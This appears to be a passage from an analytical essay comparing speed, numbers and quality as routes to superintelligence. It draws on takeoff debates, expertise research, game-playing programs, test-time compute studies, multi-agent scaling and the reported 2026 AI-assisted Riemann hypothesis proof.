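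Hanson's gradual forecast is still very fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that the world economy will come to double in between a month and a year, compared with about fifteen years now. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the growth will be concentrated in one project.

To overtake everyone else, a single project has to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible because an AI could use each gain to improve its own mind. Farming, science and computers did not let anyone enlarge their brain or rewrite how it works. Hanson replies that better software also helps the people and AI systems outside the project, so the leader gains little on them.

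Both forecasts allow for quality superintelligence eventually. A sudden, local takeoff is more likely if a few general insights account for most of the difference between a good mind and a better one. If the difference comes from thousands of separate improvements, many groups will probably contribute and none will get far ahead. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open, listing new AI paradigms and large groups of AI agents as separate routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling up existing systems and AI improving itself.

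### What human experts do

Sotala uses research on human expertise to examine what better thinking consists of. Novices tend to weigh their options one by one and often still choose badly, because they don't know what is relevant. Experts usually recognise the situation and know what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. At first he attributed the decision to extrasensory perception.

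When experts don't recognise a situation, they mentally simulate how it arose and what each action would lead to. These simulations involve about three causal factors and six steps, and Klein suspects that working memory sets the limit. Choosing the right factors matters a great deal. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts named only the first two and relied mostly on their political leanings.

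A forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock allows a rough comparison between having better thinkers and having more thinkers. It scored forecasts from 0 (best) to 2, with random guessing scoring 0.5. After the first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Luck may explain some of this difference, since the superforecasters earned their title by doing well, but their score improved to 0.07 in the second year. Working in teams improved forecasters' scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year, a large part of that year's gap between the two groups. But the superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. The tournament did not test whether a large enough team of ordinary forecasters could have matched them.

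Sotala describes several ways in which an AI could improve on human experts. He does not sort them by Bostrom's three kinds, but most of them fit one:

| Possible advantage | How it would help | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing every experience closely | Chess students learn most by comparing their moves with a grandmaster's, but can only keep this up for short periods | Mostly speed |
| Studying many cases at once | An AI could learn from a vast number of games in parallel | Numbers |
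| Several streams of attention | Each could research one part of a question while another watched the whole | Numbers, if the streams share what they learn |
| Larger working memory | A simulation could include many more interacting factors | Quality |
| Learning more from each example | An AI could adapt to a new situation after seeing less of it | Quality, sometimes aided by speed |

Working memory is the best candidate for an advantage that extra speed or more copies of a mind would not provide. People's working memory may differ because some people are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which would make it partly a matter of how the brain's networks operate. Sotala notes that giving a simulated brain more computer memory would not by itself enlarge its working memory. A designer would have to change the brain itself. Human-level minds can still partly get around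 this limit by building computer models with thousands of variables. The difficulty is combining very different models in one simulation, which superforecasters seem to do only partly and intuitively.

Greater ability also continues to help people who are already very able. Sotala cites a long-running study of mathematically precocious youth, which followed more than 5,000 gifted people. Within the top 1% by ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter earned patents, compared with 19% of people at the one-in-10,000 level. These large differences don't show that numbers cannot substitute for quality. The chance that at least one of five people from the lowest quarter would hold a patent is about the same as the chance that one person at the one-in-10,000 level would. Settling the matter would require knowing whether the most able people made inventions that the others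 could not have made together.

All these advantages disappear where the world becomes unpredictable. Experts develop good judgement only where events follow stable patterns and they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters work in these conditions, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. Forecasts of world politics are fairly accurate up to a year ahead but approach chance at three to five years. Still, some of these limits depend on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and a more capable mind might find patterns where people see none.

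Sotala became more cautious about how fast a takeoff could be. In a 2016 draft of the same paper, he thought it plausible that AI systems could become dominant actors within days or weeks. In the revised version, he says only that he can't rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in "a relatively brief time". He adds that progress would be fastest if it required larger simulations and more streams of attention but no genuinely new ideas. Computing power would then largely drive a rapid takeoff.

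### More time and more thinkers

Yudkowsky doubts that faster people would amount to a superintelligence, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. But he thinks extra time is more valuable than extra thinkers, because many discoveries can only be made after earlier ones. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so a person can complete only about nine million successive steps in a day. An ordinary processor from 2013 could complete about 10¹⁴ steps in the same time, although each was much simpler than a thought.

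Faster thinking helps less where progress has to wait for equipment, as Kelly objected. But Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits research more than equipment does. Astronomers are an exception, since they schedule every minute on their telescopes, so thinking faster would do little to speed up their work.

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence on the effect of adding more minds is a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and five strong players advising. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky attributes the team's loss partly to limited communication, because players could share their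 analysis only in words and the strongest could not copy their skill into the rest.

The game is weaker evidence than it appears. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, while the team had no access to his analysis. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than he was, so we can infer little from the result about how 5,000 copies of one grandmaster would play.

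Science may be a better test, and Yudkowsky thinks it scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The world had far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than in the forty years before, yet in his judgement it changed no faster. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. As a more specific example, he suggests that Intel added researchers at about the rate needed to keep improving its chips at the usual pace, which would mean that each researcher contributed less and less.

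Whether Karnofsky's population of AI workers would face such falling returns depends on what causes them. If problems get harder, or each discovery has to wait for the one before, AI copies will run into the same obstacle. Yudkowsky also considers human causes. Established scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, large organisations may leave room for only a few people to do important work, and universities may know how to produce PhDs but not good scientists. AI systems could avoid at least the last problem by copying the skills of their best researcher. Nobody knows how much of the slowdown each explanation accounts for, so we can't predict from the record of human science how well a million copies would do.

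Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are more hopeful about what numbers can achieve. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of living and thinking together. Language let knowledge build up across generations, so nobody had to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy later let institutions plan beyond a single lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but he was part of a system that could manage what he could not. They expect the next leap to come from mixed groups of people and AI agents, and think that designing good institutions for these groups will matter as much as building better agents.

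The scribe is a good example of how a collective can do something no member understands. But the history does not show that better individual minds were unnecessary. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but they have not developed writing or law. Evans and colleagues themselves cite the finding that primate intelligence increased with social group size. If living in larger groups favoured cleverer individuals, the social change also produced better minds.

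## Evidence from game-playing programs and research AI

Researchers can switch off a game-playing program's search and measure how well it plays on judgement alone, which they cannot do with a person. This makes board games the cleanest way to test whether a stronger player judges positions better or only examines more of them.

### Move 37 and play without search

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning, and both guided a search through possible continuations. The first network, which had learned from strong human players, gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play move 37. AlphaGo played it anyway because the second network,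 trained on AlphaGo's games against itself, rated the resulting positions highly. AlphaGo therefore found the move by searching, but the search relied on better judgement of positions than human players had.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) compared its Elo rating with and without search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

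| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without looking ahead at all, the network was almost as strong as a program that had beaten a professional. The full program, which added search, was 2,130 Elo points stronger, so the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against it. Earlier Go programs that searched without a good network never got past strong amateur level.

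Chess programs show that good judgement can make up for a large disadvantage in speed. In a 2018 match, AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, examined about 60,000 positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. These position counts somewhat overstate AlphaZero's disadvantage, because it did far more arithmetic on each position. Stockfish has since added a neural network.

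AlphaGo Zero's judgement came from search. During training it searched before each move, and its network learned to predict what the search would choose, which made the next search better. A fast mind can likewise use its speed to improve the quality of its thinking, but only if it can learn from its own deliberation, which Vinge's sped-up dog can't.

### What it costs to replace training with search

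In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much search a program needs during play to make up for less training. He trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied how much they searched. A program with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. A program with a thousandth of the training compute would need roughly 3,400 times as much search on every move to match a fully trained one.

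In Hex, a weaker program can match a better one if it uses much more compute. Jones tested this only on boards up to nine cells by nine, though, on which the best programs play perfectly. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step up in board size, and nobody knows whether extra compute would make up for weaker play at the same rate on much harder problems.

In language models, whether extra computing power can substitute for a larger model seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra computing power while it worked on mathematics problems. On problems it already solved some of the time, it could then outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, the extra computing power helped very little.

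### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn what a better player knows. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

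Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from practice. A more important limitation is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker program could learn. The study shows that people can learn some of what a better player knows, but it doesn't measure how much they can't learn.

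Professional Go players also seem to have learned from superhuman programs, though they still cannot beat them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose markedly after these programs appeared.

A program can achieve superhuman results in a game and still judge some positions badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders, and human experts could learn the method and win without a computer's help. AlphaZero's judgement is also useless outside board games, so it is better than ours in quality only within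 a very narrow domain.

### Giving a weaker model many attempts

General AI models allow a more direct version of the substitution test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.001, the chance is 63% in a thousand attempts and 99% in five thousand. If p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many copies of the model try.

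In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test, the original model led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. The training had apparently made the models more reliable at what they could already do, an advantage that extra copies of the original model can match. By contrast, models that learned from a stronger model's answers solved problems they could not solve before.

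Later work disputes how far this finding holds. A model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and on a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained model stayed ahead of the original. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, so guessing doesn't explain all the right answers. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. It seems that short training mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer training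 can add new abilities.

These comparisons also depend on being able to pick out a correct attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model try to fix real software bugs and used automatic tests to check the results. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, more than the best single-attempt system of the time. On mathematics problems without such a checker, they chose the most common answer, and accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

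### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen.

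These results did not depend on huge numbers of copies. OpenAI attributes almost all of them to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). They note that this rules out swarms of 10,000 agents like those used before.

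A person talking for eight hours would produce about 100,000 tokens, so by this crude measure each result took the equivalent of between two working weeks and most of a working year of human thinking. Specialists have spent far longer than that on many open problems. Unless these problems had been neglected, the model must have had some advantage besides the amount of thinking it did. That could be better judgement, or just a memory that covers the literature of every field.

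One of the October results was a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 the best known method had needed a number of steps proportional to n log n for n data points. The new one needs slightly fewer because it raises log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a million points that would save less than one part in a trillion, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had proved a stronger result in November. In the standard model of such calculations, about n times the square root of log n operations are enough, and no method can use fewer. So the AI model had found room for a larger improvement, which specialists had missed for sixty years.

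### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the work took, and argues that the computing was central to the result. The work took about six weeks, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It began with an argument published by OpenAI on 6 October.

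In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. He gives the example of an older proof of a similar hypothesis in a setting that allows repeated differentiation. Whole numbers have no close equivalent of this operation, so Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand.

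The proof seems better described as making new connections between existing tools than as introducing a new concept. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador recalls this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new kind of mathematics was necessary. In an early assessment, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that the proof appears to use the full power of modern developments in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

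Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching much deeper than people can. This comparison understates Claude's ability, because a blind search through possible arguments would never reach a proof this long. Something had to pick out the promising arguments, and the chain of theta lifts looks more like the result of good judgement than of exhaustive search.

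Breadth is a better candidate for what set Claude apart. Zador sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. However, the sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names. Jay (2026) also reports, in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, that much of the proof builds background theory missing from Lean's library and that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the whole. The count may therefore exaggerate how many fields the central idea draws on.

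A large enough group of human specialists would know all 12 fields between them. But someone would have to notice that a tool from one field solves a problem in another, which is hard for an expert who knows only one of the two. A single mind that knows all the fields has an advantage in memory, but that advantage may let it find things that a divided team would miss.

### Whether mathematicians can understand it

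The original proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it basically incomprehensible. Alpöge expected the argument to be greatly simplified. Five days after his announcement, his colleague Luke Sernau, working with others and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Jay roughly estimates that this is equivalent to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which a determined group of specialists could read.

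People can read the proof without yet understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with help from AI, but it derives the main inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also does not derive the hardest arithmetic estimate. Both explain how the conclusion follows from that estimate, but neither yet explains in human terms why the estimate holds.

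De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, not the AI's ability. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do many new things with them. Two weeks after the announcement, it is far too early to conclude that the Riemann proof contains anything people can't learn.

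### Research without a proof checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test. Much research has no such test. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which evaluated six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

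Better instructions or more copies might correct the models' habit of relying on a first attempt. Their failure to recognise important findings is more serious, because a million copies would gain little from a million results if they could not tell which ones mattered. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they would make poor judges of one another's work.

The reuse of ideas fits Lerchner's hypothesis about AI trained on human concepts, which Genewein and colleagues discuss as the "abstraction barrier". If the hypothesis is true, such AI may exceed people only in speed and memory, which would make it a speed and collective superintelligence but never a quality superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't refute this, since they learned without human examples. The Riemann proof doesn't settle it either, because it combines concepts that people already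 had. But the proof does show how much an AI could achieve even if the hypothesis is true.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI given only the information Einstein had could discover general relativity. The training data would have to exclude everything written afterwards, leaving far less text than today's models learn from, so a failure could reflect a lack of data. Success would show only that the AI had matched the best human thinking. To distinguish quality from numbers, the testers would also need to give weaker models many more attempts. Those models could check their guesses against a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about and that general relativity explained.

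It is also hard to say what counts as a new concept. Einstein took most of his mathematics from existing geometry, and his new idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Someone who looked only at the mathematics might have called his theory a recombination too.

### How much extra agents help

Groups of agents help most when the work divides into parts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. On a financial analysis task that agents could split up, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task whose steps depended on one another, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. The tested models date from 2025, so the threshold may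 be different today.

Agents can also check each other. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that a July 2026 proof came from a prompt instructing the model to delegate work to up to 64 parallel agents. The article adds that combining agents is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

Simple majority voting can make a group less accurate than its individual members. If each of 101 agents independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. This is why accuracy on a mixture of easy and hard questions can rise at first and then fall as votes are added, as Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* Copies of one model also tend to share its mistakes,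 so their votes are less independent than this calculation assumes.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of agents did 90% better than a single agent on an internal test of research questions, largely because the team could use more tokens. But switching to the next version of the model produced a larger improvement than doubling the number of tokens.
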